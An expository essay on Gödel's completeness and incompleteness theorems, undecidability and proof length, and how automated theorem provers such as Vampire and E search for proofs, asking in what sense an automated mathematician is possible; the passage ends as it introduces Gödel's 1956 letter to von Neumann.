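# Gödel's completeness and incompleteness theorems and whether an automated mathematician can be built

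## What an automated mathematician would have to do

The logician Kurt Gödel proved his completeness theorem and two incompleteness theorems between 1929 and 1931, before electronic computers existed. They bear on automated mathematics because they concern proofs that a person or a machine can check by following rules, without understanding the subject. The completeness theorem shows that whatever follows from a set of axioms in standard first-order logic has a proof from those axioms. The incompleteness theorems show that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that contains a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some questions about the whole numbers open and cannot prove its own consistency.

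Whether this rules out an automated mathematician depends on which of at least four things the phrase means. Distinguishing them requires some terminology.

### Hilbert's questions

Gödel was answering questions that the German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) had raised. In Paris in 1900, Hilbert said that mathematics contains no "ignorabimus", no question whose answer must stay unknown (Glasman 2026, *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*). In the 1920s he turned this conviction into a programme to write all of mathematics in axioms and symbols, then prove, by reasoning only about finite strings of signs, that no contradiction can be derived (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hilbert's Program*). In a 1928 textbook, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked whether their rules of logic suffice to derive every formula that is correct in every domain of objects. They also wanted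 a mechanical method for deciding whether any given formula is one of these. This is the "decision problem", which Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, traces back to the same conviction. Gödel proved that the rules suffice in his 1929 dissertation, which he published in 1930. On 7 September 1930, at a conference in Königsberg, he announced the first incompleteness theorem. The next day, in the same city and unaware of this, Hilbert declared, "We must know. We shall know." Gödel's paper with both incompleteness theorems appeared in 1931. In 1936 the American logician Alonzo Church and the English mathematician Alan Turing (1936, *On Computable Numbers*) independently proved that no mechanical method solves the decision problem.

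### Proofs that a program can check

In the Hamburg lecture *The Foundations of Mathematics*, Hilbert (1927) proposed to turn every mathematical proposition into a formula and every proof into an array of formulas, so that one could inspect a proof as an object, like numerals on a page.

A formula is a string of symbols that obeys a fixed grammar. The language of arithmetic uses these symbols: 0; S, for "the next number after", so that S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2; +, × and =; variables such as x and y; and the logical signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then), ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). A sentence is a formula in which every variable is bound by ∀ or ∃. For example, x + S0 = SS0 is a formula whose truth depends on x, while ∃x (x + S0 = SS0) is a true sentence.

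Axioms are the formulas one may write down without justification. A rule of inference lets one derive a new formula from earlier ones. Hilbert's main rule, modus ponens, lets one derive B from A and A → B. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, defines a proof as a finite sequence of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements by modus ponens. A theorem is the last statement of a proof.

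The usual axioms for the whole numbers make up Peano arithmetic, or PA, named after the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, who published an early version in 1889:

- ∀x (Sx ≠ 0). Zero comes after no number.
- ∀x ∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y). Different numbers have different successors.
- ∀x (x + 0 = x) and ∀x ∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)). These two fix addition.
- ∀x (x × 0 = 0) and ∀x ∀y (x × Sy = (x × y) + x). These two fix multiplication.
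- Induction: (A(0) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → A(Sx))) → ∀x A(x), for every formula A(x) of the language.

Induction is a pattern with one axiom for each formula A(x), so PA has infinitely many axioms. A program cannot store them all, but it can still check proofs because it can tell whether a given formula is one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls this a routine mechanical task. Induction takes this form because PA uses first-order logic, in which "for all" and "there is" range only over objects, here numbers. Second-order logic also lets them range over sets of numbers, so it can state induction in one sentence.

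Hilbert's example shows why PA needs induction. Anyone can verify 1 + 3 = 3 + 1 by counting, and the addition axioms prove each such case separately, but proving the general law 1 + x = x + 1 requires induction. Since 1 is S0, we first prove S0 + x = Sx. For x = 0, this is an instance of the first addition axiom. If it holds for x, then S0 + Sx = S(S0 + x) = SSx by the second addition axiom, so it also holds for Sx. By induction, it holds for all x. The addition axioms alone give x + S0 = S(x + 0) = Sx, so both sides of the general law equal Sx.

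A complete proof with nothing left out can be very short. Here is one that 1 is not 0:

1. ∀x(Sx≠0)
2. ∀x(Sx≠0) → S0≠0
3. S0≠0

The first line is an axiom of PA. The middle line is an axiom of logic, since what holds of everything holds of 0. The last line follows from these two by modus ponens. A checking program compares the first line with its list of axioms, symbol by symbol. It confirms that the middle line has the shape "∀x A(x) → A(t)" by substituting 0 for x in A(x) and comparing the result with the part after the arrow. Then it confirms that the middle line consists of the first line, an arrow and the last line. These checks only compare symbols, so they don't depend on what a number is.

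A formal system is a language together with axioms and rules of inference, such that a computer can check whether any given text is a proof. PA is one, and so is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians do not normally write proofs in this style, and Nesterov knows of none who has ever tried to submit an article whose proofs keep strictly to Hilbert's system. Proof assistants such as Lean narrow the gap between ordinary and formal proofs. They are programs in which people and other programs write proofs that a computer can check. Their languages are richer than PA's, but the principle is the same as in the three lines above.

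### Proof and truth

Unlike proof, truth depends on what the symbols stand for. A structure consists of a collection of objects and a meaning for each symbol. Every sentence is either true or false in a given structure, whether or not anyone can tell which. For example, ∃x (x + x = S0) is true in the fractions, where x can be one half, but false in the whole numbers.

A model of a set of axioms is a structure in which all of them are true. A clock face with the hours 0 to 11, where S means "one hour later", is not a model of PA, because the hour after 11 is 0, which violates PA's first axiom. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … are the standard model of PA, and "true" with no structure named means true in this model. PA also has other models, called non-standard models.

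A sentence is a consequence of some axioms if it is true in every model of them. This is a very different property from having a proof. A proof is a finite text that one can hold and check. The models of PA are infinitely many, each of them infinite, and no program could go through them. It took a theorem, Gödel's completeness theorem, to show that in first-order logic the consequences of a set of axioms are exactly the sentences with proofs. (This also makes a difference of usage harmless: the University of Waterloo's *Axioms & Computability*, a set of lecture notes, uses "theorem" for a sentence true in every model.)

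Logicians use the word "complete" differently for logics and for theories. A logic is complete if every consequence has a proof. Hilbert and Ackermann asked about this property in 1928, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) quotes. A theory is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Gödel showed that first-order logic is complete and that PA, a theory written in that logic, is incomplete. These results are consistent because a sentence that PA neither proves nor disproves is true in some models of PA and false in others. It is therefore not a consequence of the axioms, so the completeness of the logic gives no reason to expect a proof of it.

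A theory can be incomplete simply because it lacks a needed axiom, and some interesting theories are complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication, which Mojżesz Presburger showed to be complete in 1929, and Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both operations. Gödel found that no consistent formal system can prove every truth about the whole numbers with addition and multiplication, however many axioms one adds.

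### Consistent, sound, decidable

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Hilbert noticed that a system for arithmetic is consistent exactly when it cannot prove 0 ≠ 0, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every formula. An inconsistent system is complete, but only in the useless sense that it proves everything.

A sound system proves only true sentences. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove false sentences. For example, the system whose only axiom beyond logic is ∃x (Sx = 0) is consistent, because the clock face is a model of it, but the axiom is false of the natural numbers.

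A sentence is independent of some axioms if they neither prove nor refute it. For example, the general law 1 + x = x + 1 is independent of the axioms of PA without induction. Those axioms cannot refute the law, because they and the law are both true of the natural numbers, but proving it from PA requires induction.

The last two terms describe what programs can do with unlimited time and memory. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single program answers every one of them correctly. It is semi-decidable if a single program answers yes whenever yes is correct, and otherwise either answers no or runs forever. "Is this text a proof in PA?" is decidable. "Does this sentence have a proof in PA?" is semi-decidable, because a program can generate all texts in order of length, check each one, and stop if it finds a proof of the sentence. If there is no proof, the search never ends, and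 there is no general way to know during the search whether a proof will be found. This problem would not arise in a consistent and complete system, because a program could search for proofs of the sentence and its negation at the same time and would be certain to find one of them.

Many famous conjectures are universal arithmetical statements, which logicians call Π1 sentences. Such a statement claims that every natural number passes a test a computer can run. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. This kind of search, testing the numbers in turn, will eventually find a counterexample if the statement is false, but it can never prove that the statement is true. The claim that a formal system is consistent is also a Π1 sentence, because it means that no text, however long, is a proof of 0 ≠ 0 in that system.

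### Four meanings of "automated mathematician"

The most modest candidate is *a machine that lists every theorem of a fixed system*. The search just described does this for PA or ZFC if it is left running and prints each theorem it finds. The completeness theorem determines what the list contains, and the work of Church and Turing shows what one cannot learn by waiting for it. The machine is far too slow to be useful as a working mathematician. Suppose it uses an alphabet of sixteen symbols, which is enough for PA. The three-line proof that 1 is not 0 is 27 symbols long, counting the line breaks, and more than 10³¹ texts are shorter. At a trillion texts a second, the machine would need about fifty times the present age of the universe to reach that proof. Much of the field of automated proof consists of methods that skip nearly all of the nonsensical texts.

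*A machine that answers every question of arithmetic correctly* would be far more powerful, but the first incompleteness theorem rules it out. If such a machine existed, we could take as axioms all the sentences to which it answers yes. A program could recognize these axioms by asking the machine, so they would form a formal system that is consistent and settles every sentence of arithmetic. Gödel proved that no such system exists. This argument applies whatever the machine's hardware or design.

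An automated mathematician could also be *a machine that can in principle prove whatever people can prove*. "In principle" sets aside limits of time, memory and lifespan, for both people and the machine. A closely related thesis, which philosophers call mechanism, holds that some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that an idealized human mind can prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose have argued from the incompleteness theorems that no such machine can match people, while Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion. The theorems alone do not settle the dispute, because they concern provability in one given system at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a sentence that one system cannot prove has a trivial proof in another that adopts it as an axiom. An argument that people can prove more than any machine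 therefore needs a further premise about people, for instance that they can always recognize when a system is consistent, and the disagreement is mostly about such premises.

Finally, people may have in mind *a machine that outdoes mathematicians in practice on problems they care about*. It has to find proofs that working mathematicians want, and find them sooner or more often than they do, but it need not answer every question or match an idealized human mind. Gödel's theorems bear least directly on this goal. Neither a person nor a machine can settle a question independent of ZFC by a proof in ZFC. Either could settle it by adopting a new axiom, though they might not have good grounds for the axiom. For the rest of ordinary mathematics, a systematic list of ZFC proofs would eventually include any proof that exists, and the practical question is how a machine can find it.

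## Finding a proof: the completeness theorem

A machine that lists every theorem of a system can find only sentences that have proofs. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that, in first-order logic, every consequence of the axioms has a proof.

### Two forms of one theorem

The theorem has a form about proofs and a form about models:

- If a sentence is true in every model of some first-order axioms, it has a proof from those axioms.
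- Every consistent set of first-order axioms has a model.

Conversely, every sentence that has a proof from a set of axioms is a consequence of them. This is easy to show, because the axioms of logic are true in every structure and modus ponens never leads from true sentences to a false one.

The two forms are equivalent. Suppose every consequence has a proof, and take axioms that have no model. Every sentence is then a consequence of the axioms, because they have no model in which it could fail. This includes contradictions such as B ∧ ¬B, so the axioms prove a contradiction and are inconsistent. Consistent axioms must therefore have a model.

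Now suppose instead that every consistent set of axioms has a model, and let A be a sentence that some set of axioms does not prove. Adding ¬A to the axioms cannot produce a contradiction, because deriving a contradiction from ¬A would prove A from the original axioms. So the enlarged set is consistent and has a model. The axioms are true and A is false in that model, so A is not a consequence of the axioms. Hence every consequence of the axioms has a proof.

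This argument also contains the method that most automated provers use. To prove A, they add ¬A to the axioms and look for a contradiction.

### Henkin's proof

Most textbooks follow an argument that the American logician Leon Henkin published in 1949. It starts from consistent axioms T and builds a model of them. Consistency is only a fact about strings of symbols, so it isn't obvious where the model's objects should come from. Henkin used the names in the language itself as the objects.

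The language may have too few names. Suppose the axioms are ∃x P(x) and ¬P(c), where c is the only name. If c is the only object in a structure where ¬P(c) is true, then ∃x P(x) is false there. So for every formula A(x), Henkin first adds a new name w, called a witness, and the axiom ∃x A(x) → A(w). If anything satisfies A, then w does. The new names create new formulas, which need witnesses too, so he repeats the step once for each natural number.

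Adding a witness axiom is safe. If it made T inconsistent, T would prove its negation, and hence both ∃x A(x) and ¬A(w). But T contains no information about the new name w, so the same proof with a variable in place of w would show ∀x ¬A(x). T would then have been inconsistent from the start. Adding all the witness axioms is safe as well, because a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them. (The same observation about finite proofs yields the compactness theorem: axioms have a model if every finite selection from them has one.)

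Next, Henkin extends the theory so that, for each sentence of the enlarged language, it contains either that sentence or its negation. He lists the sentences and goes through them in order. If a sentence is consistent with everything accepted so far, he accepts it. Otherwise he accepts its negation, which the accepted sentences already prove. The resulting theory, T*, is consistent, because a contradiction would show up at some finite stage, and every stage is consistent.

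We can then build the model from T*. Every object in it is represented by a term without variables, which is either a name or something the function symbols make from names, such as S0 + w. Two terms represent the same object if T* contains the equation between them. P holds of the object represented by t if T* contains P(t). In the example, T* contains P(w) and ¬P(c), so w and c represent different objects and both axioms are true in the model.

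It remains to check that a sentence is true in this structure exactly when T* contains it. For the simplest sentences this holds by construction. For longer ones the proof is by induction on the number of logical signs. ¬A is true exactly when A is not, which is when T* lacks A, and T* lacks A exactly when it contains ¬A. The argument for A ∧ B is similar. If T* contains ∃x A(x), it also contains A(w) for the witness w. A(w) has fewer signs, so it is true in the structure, and so is ∃x A(x). Conversely, if ∃x A(x) is true, some object satisfies A. That object has a name t, so T* contains A(t) and therefore ∃x A(x). One can rewrite "for all" as "there is no … that fails to", and the other signs in terms of these. Since T* includes T, every axiom of T is true in the structure.

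No program can carry out this construction in general, because each step requires knowing whether accepting the next sentence on the list would produce a contradiction, and a search that has found no contradiction so far may still find one later. When the starting theory is PA, T* settles every sentence of arithmetic. By the first incompleteness theorem no consistent formal system does that, so no computer could recognize the sentences of T*. Henkin's proof shows that a model exists without giving a way to compute it.

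By the completeness theorem, if A follows from the axioms, a machine that searches through all texts will find a proof of it. Without the theorem, a fruitless search might mean that the rules of inference were too weak, and someone would have to find better ones. The theorem shows that Hilbert and Ackermann's rules will always be enough, so only the order of the search can be improved.

### Herbrand's theorem

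The first big improvement is to list instances of the axioms instead of texts. The French logician Jacques Herbrand showed in his 1930 dissertation that this is enough.

The method starts by removing every "there is". The sentence ∀x ∃y R(x, y) becomes ∀x R(x, g(x)), where the new function symbol g picks out a suitable y for each x. The term g(x) is like Henkin's witness, except that it may depend on x. The new sentence has a model exactly when the old one has, which is enough for a search for contradictions. Every axiom now makes a claim about all values of its variables, and substituting terms such as a or f(f(a)) for those variables gives its instances. By Herbrand's theorem, the axioms are contradictory exactly when some finite set of their instances is contradictory in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which treats each statement P(t) as true or false and ignores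 its inner structure.

Suppose the axioms are P(a) and ∀x (P(x) → P(f(x))), and the goal is P(f(f(a))). For a concrete reading, let a be 0, let f(x) be x + 2, and let P(x) mean that x is even. The goal is then that 4 is even. Two instances of the general axiom suffice:

- P(a)
- P(a) → P(f(a))
- P(f(a)) → P(f(f(a)))
- ¬P(f(f(a)))

The four lines contain three different statements, each true or false, so there are eight cases to check. No case makes all four lines true.

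Gödel's own completeness proof of 1929 ran along similar lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reduced the problem to sentences of forms like ∀x ∃y R(x, y) and considered longer and longer finite chains, starting with R(x₀, x₁), then R(x₀, x₁) ∧ R(x₁, x₂). If some chain is contradictory in propositional logic, the original sentence is refutable. If none is, the truth assignments that satisfy the chains form an infinite tree in which every point has finitely many branches. Such a tree has an infinite path, which describes a model. In a letter of 1967 Gödel called the theorem "an almost trivial consequence" of a 1923 paper by the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem. He thought logicians had missed it because they distrusted reasoning about infinite totalities.

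A program can follow Herbrand directly by generating instances, testing them for a propositional contradiction, and generating more if there is none. Programs that perform this test, known as SAT solvers, have become very fast. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi reported in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence to Assist Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) that they can handle problems with millions of variables. The difficulty is the number of instances. An axiom with five variables has ten billion instances over a hundred terms, and almost all of them are useless.

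Some provers still work this way, with better methods for choosing instances. Connect++ and SATResetCoP, two University of Cambridge provers that competed in 2026, collect instances during a different kind of search and pass them to a SAT solver, as their developers explain in Sutcliffe (2026), *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*.

### Resolution

In 1965 the logician John Alan Robinson published a rule of inference that avoids most of the guessing. It works on clauses, which are statements joined by "or" (∨), each with or without a "not" (¬) in front. The axiom P(x) → P(f(x)) becomes the clause ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x)), where x stands for any object.

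In propositional logic, resolution takes A ∨ p and B ∨ ¬p and derives A ∨ B. This is correct because if p is false, A must hold, and if p is true, B must hold. From p and ¬p alone, resolution derives the empty clause, which contains nothing and so can never be true. This is the contradiction the prover searches for.

Robinson extended the rule to clauses with variables. Two statements must match before they can cancel, and a procedure called unification finds the most general substitution that makes them match. To match P(x) with P(f(y)), it replaces x with f(y) and leaves y open, so a single step covers infinitely many instances. If a is a constant, no substitution makes P(a) match P(f(y)), so the prover skips that pair.

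Here is the example about P again, now by resolution. The prover starts from three clauses, the last of which denies the goal:

1. P(a)
2. ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(x))
3. ¬P(f(f(a)))

It then needs three steps:

4. ¬P(f(a)), from 3 and 2. Putting f(a) for x turns P(f(x)) into P(f(f(a))), which cancels against clause 3.
5. ¬P(a), from 4 and 2, this time with a for x.
6. The empty clause, from 5 and 1.

In terms of even numbers, if 4 is not even then 2 is not, and if 2 is not then 0 is not, but 0 is even. Unification produced the values f(a) and a for x from the goal, so nobody had to suggest them.

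Resolution is complete for refutation, meaning that it can derive the empty clause from any set of clauses that has no model. By Herbrand's theorem, some finite set of instances of these clauses is contradictory, and propositional resolution can refute any such set. Each step on the instances corresponds to a step on the general clauses behind them, provided the rule also merges statements that a substitution makes identical. Without merging, resolution can never refute the pair P(x) ∨ P(y) and ¬P(u) ∨ ¬P(v), because every clause it derives also has two parts.

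A prover can still run forever, even on the small example. Clause 2 resolves with itself to give ¬P(x) ∨ P(f(f(x))), then the same clause with three f's, then four, and so on. A prover that took only these steps would never reach the goal, which is three steps away. To keep the guarantee, a prover has to use every clause eventually, and to be fast it has to pick good clauses early.

### Vampire and E

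The two best-known descendants of Robinson's method are Vampire, whose first version Andrei Voronkov finished in 1993, and E, by Stephan Schulz of DHBW Stuttgart. Both use superposition, an extension of resolution with special rules for equations. Given the equation f(f(x)) = x, a superposition prover replaces f(f(a)) with a inside other clauses but never makes the reverse replacement, because a fixed ordering of terms determines which side is simpler. This avoids many unnecessary steps, and the method is still complete.

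*The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vampire searches for a proof. Vampire negates the conjecture, converts everything into clauses, and sorts these into active clauses, which have already taken part in inferences, and passive ones, which are waiting. It picks a passive clause, combines it with the active ones, simplifies the results and repeats. Simplification includes discarding clauses that others make redundant. For example, once P(x) holds for every x, the clause P(f(a)) ∨ Q(b) is redundant. Sometimes Vampire runs out of new clauses without finding a contradiction, which shows that no proof exists if its rules were complete in that run.

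Induction needs extra treatment because a prover can't start with infinitely many induction axioms. Vampire generates them as it goes, guided by the search. Bártek and colleagues give the example of proving that the sums of two lists of real numbers add up to the sum of the joined list. The denied goal is that this fails for two particular lists. Vampire forms the induction axiom for exactly this property of the first list, resolves it against the denied goal, and finds a refutation at once. The proof is 19 lines long.

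A prover's success depends mostly on how it chooses the next clause, and no single policy suits every problem. Provers therefore run several strategies, each for part of the available time. Schulz reports in the competition proceedings that he tested about 1,615 strategies for E and built 420 of them into the program, which selects among them by simple features such as the number of clauses. The version of Vampire that competed in 2026 can also use a neural network to choose the clause.

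The competition, CASC, takes place every year. Its organizer, Sutcliffe, draws the problems from a public library called TPTP, then shuffles the formulas and reverses equations at random so that no system benefits from how a problem is laid out. The rules require entrants to be sound, and the organizers test this by giving them sentences that do not follow from the axioms. The rules sensibly do not require completeness, since a complete search that would take a thousand years scores nothing, and some of the fastest strategies discard clauses that a proof might have needed. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026), on connecting Vampire to the proof assistant Agda, notes that Vampire has such incomplete configurations, in which it may give up.

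In 2025 Vampire became the first system to win all eight divisions of the theorem-proving world championship (CIIRC CTU, *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship*, 2025). On 27 July 2026 it won every division again, in a field of 23 systems (TU Wien Informatics, *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI*, 2026). According to TPTP's 2025 scores, Vampire 5.0 solved 455 of 500 first-order theorems, E solved 364, and Prover9 solved 119. The organizers keep Prover9 in its 2009 version as a fixed point of comparison.

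Vampire's score of 455 out of 500 is not an estimate of the share of mathematics it can prove, because the selection leaves out problems that nearly every system solves and those that none has solved. Developers also tune their strategies on the library the problems come from. Vampire solved 33 of the 43 problems that were new that year (77%) and 422 of the 457 older ones (92%). Tuning may explain the gap, but the new problems may also have been harder.

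The Equational Theories Project, a collaboration that worked out which of several thousand algebraic laws imply which others, provides a different sort of test. For example, the law xy = yx does not imply x(yz) = (xy)z. In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, Janota (2025) ran Vampire on implications from the project. It proved all of those that hold and refuted the vast majority of the others. This difference is expected in theory, because a complete method will find a proof of any implication that holds, given enough time, but no method is certain to find a structure in which a false implication fails, which may be infinite.

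### Provers inside proof assistants

People use proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle for long proofs that no first-order prover could find unaided, but many of the steps are routine. A tool called a hammer passes such a step to an automated prover. The hammer gathers earlier theorems that might help, translates them and the goal into the prover's language, waits for a refutation, and turns the refutation into a proof in the assistant's language. The kernel, the small part of the assistant that checks proofs, then checks this one, so an error in the translation or the prover can waste time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

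Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer, has relied on Vampire and E for years. CASC 2025 had a division of 1,000 problems of the kind Sledgehammer sends to such provers. Vampire 5.0 solved 434 and E solved 429. E solved 36 that no other system did, which is a good reason to run several provers on the same goal.

Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) describe Vampire-Hammer, a tool they built for Lean, in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*. One of their examples is to prove that if every square in a group (a set with a multiplication that one can undo) commutes with everything, then so does aba⁻¹b⁻¹. The proof by hand depends on noticing that this product equals a² · (a⁻¹b)² · (b⁻¹)², a product of three squares. Vampire-Hammer proves the statement with a single command.

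They then ran Vampire-Hammer on 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, with ten seconds for each. It proved 96,289 of them, or 49%, including 21,158 that none of the five other automatic tools for Lean proved in the same test. Together the six tools proved 124,854, or 64%. Most of the proofs Vampire found used its newer higher-order mode, which can reason about functions and properties directly, but the hammer tries that mode first, so the split is weak evidence of which mode is stronger.

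It is impressive that a program can prove half of a large mathematical library in ten seconds per theorem, but the tools had considerable help. For each theorem, Bodingbauer and Kovács supplied the earlier results that the existing proof uses. Someone proving a new theorem has to pick those out of the whole library, and a prover given thousands of irrelevant facts spends its time deriving their consequences. Each theorem in Mathlib is also only a short step from earlier ones, because people had already worked out which intermediate statements to prove. Provers based on language models now do part of this work. A resolution prover can in principle manage without the intermediate statements, since its method is complete, but the proof it has to find may be enormously longer.

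## Knowing when to stop looking: undecidability and the length of proofs

Suppose we give a prover the two axioms about P again, P(a) and ∀x (P(x) → P(f(x))), and ask it to prove P(b), where b is a name that does not appear in the axioms. The prover adds ¬P(b) and derives P(f(a)), P(f(f(a))), P(f(f(f(a)))) and so on. None of these cancels against ¬P(b), so the search never produces the empty clause and never ends. No proof exists, but the growing list of clauses doesn't show that.

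A prover that worked only from the denied goal would stop at once here, because ¬P(b) matches nothing. But adding the axiom ∀x (P(f(x)) → P(x)) would make the same prover run forever, deriving ¬P(f(b)), ¬P(f(f(b))) and so on.

### Searching for a counterexample at the same time

A second program can look for a structure in which the axioms are true and P(b) is false. It goes through all structures with one object, then all with two, and so on. There are finitely many of each size, and the program can check each one completely. With a single object, a and b name the same thing, so P(b) is true whenever P(a) is. With two objects, there are 64 ways to interpret a, b, f and P. The axioms are true and P(b) is false when a and b name different objects, f maps each object to itself, and P holds only of the object named a. Since a provable sentence is true in every model of the axioms, P(b) has no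 proof, and both programs can stop.

Running the two programs side by side settles every question that has either a proof or a finite counterexample. Some questions have neither. Consider these axioms for an order:

- ∀x ∀y ∀z ((x < y ∧ y < z) → x < z)
- ∀x ∃y (x < y)

The two axioms do not imply that some object is less than itself, because the natural numbers satisfy both and no natural number is less than itself. But every counterexample is infinite. If we start from any object in a finite structure and keep moving to a larger one, we must eventually return to an object we have already visited, and by the first axiom that object is less than itself. So the search for a proof and the search for a finite counterexample both run forever.

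A programmer could add the natural numbers and other infinite structures with simple descriptions to the list of structures to try. This helps, but Church's theorem shows that no collection of such additions will cover every case.

### The halting problem

The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to decide, given the text of any program and an input, whether the program would eventually stop on that input. If it would, running it long enough will confirm this, so the problem is semi-decidable.

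Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program stops on a given input. From H we could build a program D that takes the text p of a program and uses H to check whether p stops when its input is p itself. If H outputs yes, D loops forever. If H outputs no, D stops. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, then H output no, which was wrong. If D loops forever, then H output yes, which was also wrong. So H does not exist.

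The argument does not depend on how H works, so it applies to a neural network running on a computer as much as to any other program. If H existed, it could settle Goldbach's conjecture. One can easily write a program that searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one, and the conjecture is true exactly when that program never stops. In the same way, H could settle any other claim that every number has some property a program can check.

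### Church's theorem

No program can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it has a proof (Church's theorem). One can prove this by describing a program's run in first-order axioms, so that a method for deciding provability would also solve the halting problem.

It is enough to do this for very simple programs, which have numbered lines and two counters that hold natural numbers. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that these can do whatever any computer program can, if one codes the input suitably. Here is one that moves a number from the first counter to the second:

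1. If the first counter is 0, go to line 3. Otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to line 2.
2. Add 1 to the second counter and go to line 1.
3. Stop.

Let R₁(x, y) mean that the run reaches line 1 with x in the first counter and y in the second, and likewise for R₂ and R₃. If the run starts with 3 in the first counter, the axioms are:

- R₁(SSS0, 0)
- ∀y (R₁(0, y) → R₃(0, y))
- ∀x ∀y (R₁(Sx, y) → R₂(x, y))
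- ∀x ∀y (R₂(x, y) → R₁(x, Sy))

The sentence ∃x ∃y R₃(x, y) then means that the program stops. Its proof follows the run from R₁(3, 0) to R₂(2, 0), R₁(2, 1) and so on until R₃(0, 3).

The same translation works for every such program. If the program stops, its run gives a proof that it stops. If it never stops, then under the intended meaning of the symbols over the natural numbers, all the axioms are true and the sentence "the program stops" is false, so that sentence has no proof. A program that decided provability would therefore solve the halting problem. Because there are finitely many axioms, they can be joined into a single sentence, "if all these axioms hold, then the program stops", so provability is undecidable even with no axioms beyond logic. It is also undecidable in PA and ZFC, provided that they never prove that a program stops when it does not, because both systems can describe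 the runs of programs.

Undecidability goes beyond incompleteness. Turing called his result "quite different from the well-known results of Gödel" in his 1936 paper (quoted in *godels lost letter*, 2009). Gödel had found sentences that a system neither proves nor refutes. Incompleteness alone would still allow a machine that correctly sorted every sentence into provable, refutable or independent, which would settle when to stop looking for a proof. Church and Turing showed that no such machine exists.

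### Equations in whole numbers

Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, asks for a method to decide whether a Diophantine equation, meaning a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, has a solution in whole numbers. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no such method exists by showing that for every program one can write down an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops. Davis, Putnam and Robinson did this in 1961 for equations that may contain variable exponents, such as 2ˣ, and in 1970 Matiyasevich completed the proof by showing how to express exponents using polynomials.

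Every universal arithmetical statement is thus equivalent to the claim that a particular equation has no solution. Even when an equation has a solution, finding it by trying numbers in turn can take a long time. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Mathematicians have a method for equations of this kind, but no method can work for all kinds.

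### Theories that a program can decide

These results do not apply to every theory. Presburger's addition-only arithmetic and Tarski's theory of the real numbers (the theory of real closed fields) are complete, so a program can decide any statement in them by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists Euclidean geometry and the multiplication-only arithmetic of positive whole numbers as decidable.

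A more direct method for addition-only arithmetic and for the real numbers is to remove the quantifiers, ∀ and ∃, one at a time. In addition-only arithmetic, ∃x (x + x = y) is true exactly when y is even, so the condition "y is even" can replace it. For the real numbers, ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0, as in school algebra. Once no quantifiers are left, a program only has to calculate with particular numbers. The method for the real numbers also works for geometry, because coordinates turn points into pairs of real numbers, and lines and circles into equations.

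The real numbers can be easier than the whole numbers they contain because no formula in the first-order language of the real numbers picks out the whole numbers. That language therefore can't express questions such as Goldbach's conjecture. Addition-only arithmetic can't express the conjecture either, because it can't define the prime numbers.

A decidable question can still take too long to answer in practice. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that there is a constant c such that every program that decides addition-only arithmetic needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some sentences of each sufficiently large length n. If c were one tenth, a sentence of 100 symbols could take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. For the real numbers, their lower bound is smaller but still exponential, at 2^(cn).

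### No formula for when to give up

No computable function of a provable sentence's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. Suppose b were such a function, so that every provable sentence of n symbols had a proof of at most b(n) symbols. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by checking all texts of up to b(n) symbols, which Church's theorem rules out. Even if the bound is a tower of a thousand exponents, some provable sentences have only longer proofs.

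*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) discusses one example, the sentence that no proof of n or fewer symbols in a system T ends in a contradiction. If T is a consistent system such as PA, the sentence is true, and T can prove it, at least by checking every text up to that length. Harvey Friedman in 1979 and Pavel Pudlák in 1986 showed that every proof of it in T has at least n^ε symbols, where ε is a fixed positive number. If n is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰, the sentence fits on one line, but a proof of it in T would not fit in the universe.

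A stronger system can shorten such proofs enormously. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and from this it quickly derives each of the sentences about PA. In 1936 Gödel announced a general result of this kind, that no computable function limits how much longer proofs in PA can be than proofs of the same sentences in a system that also reasons about sets of numbers. He never published a proof, but others later supplied one. A long fruitless search in one system may therefore be a reason for a machine to try another.

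### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Nobody can use a proof that doesn't fit in the universe, so a practical question is how quickly a machine could find proofs up to a reasonable length. Gödel wrote about this question in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann on 20 March 1956.

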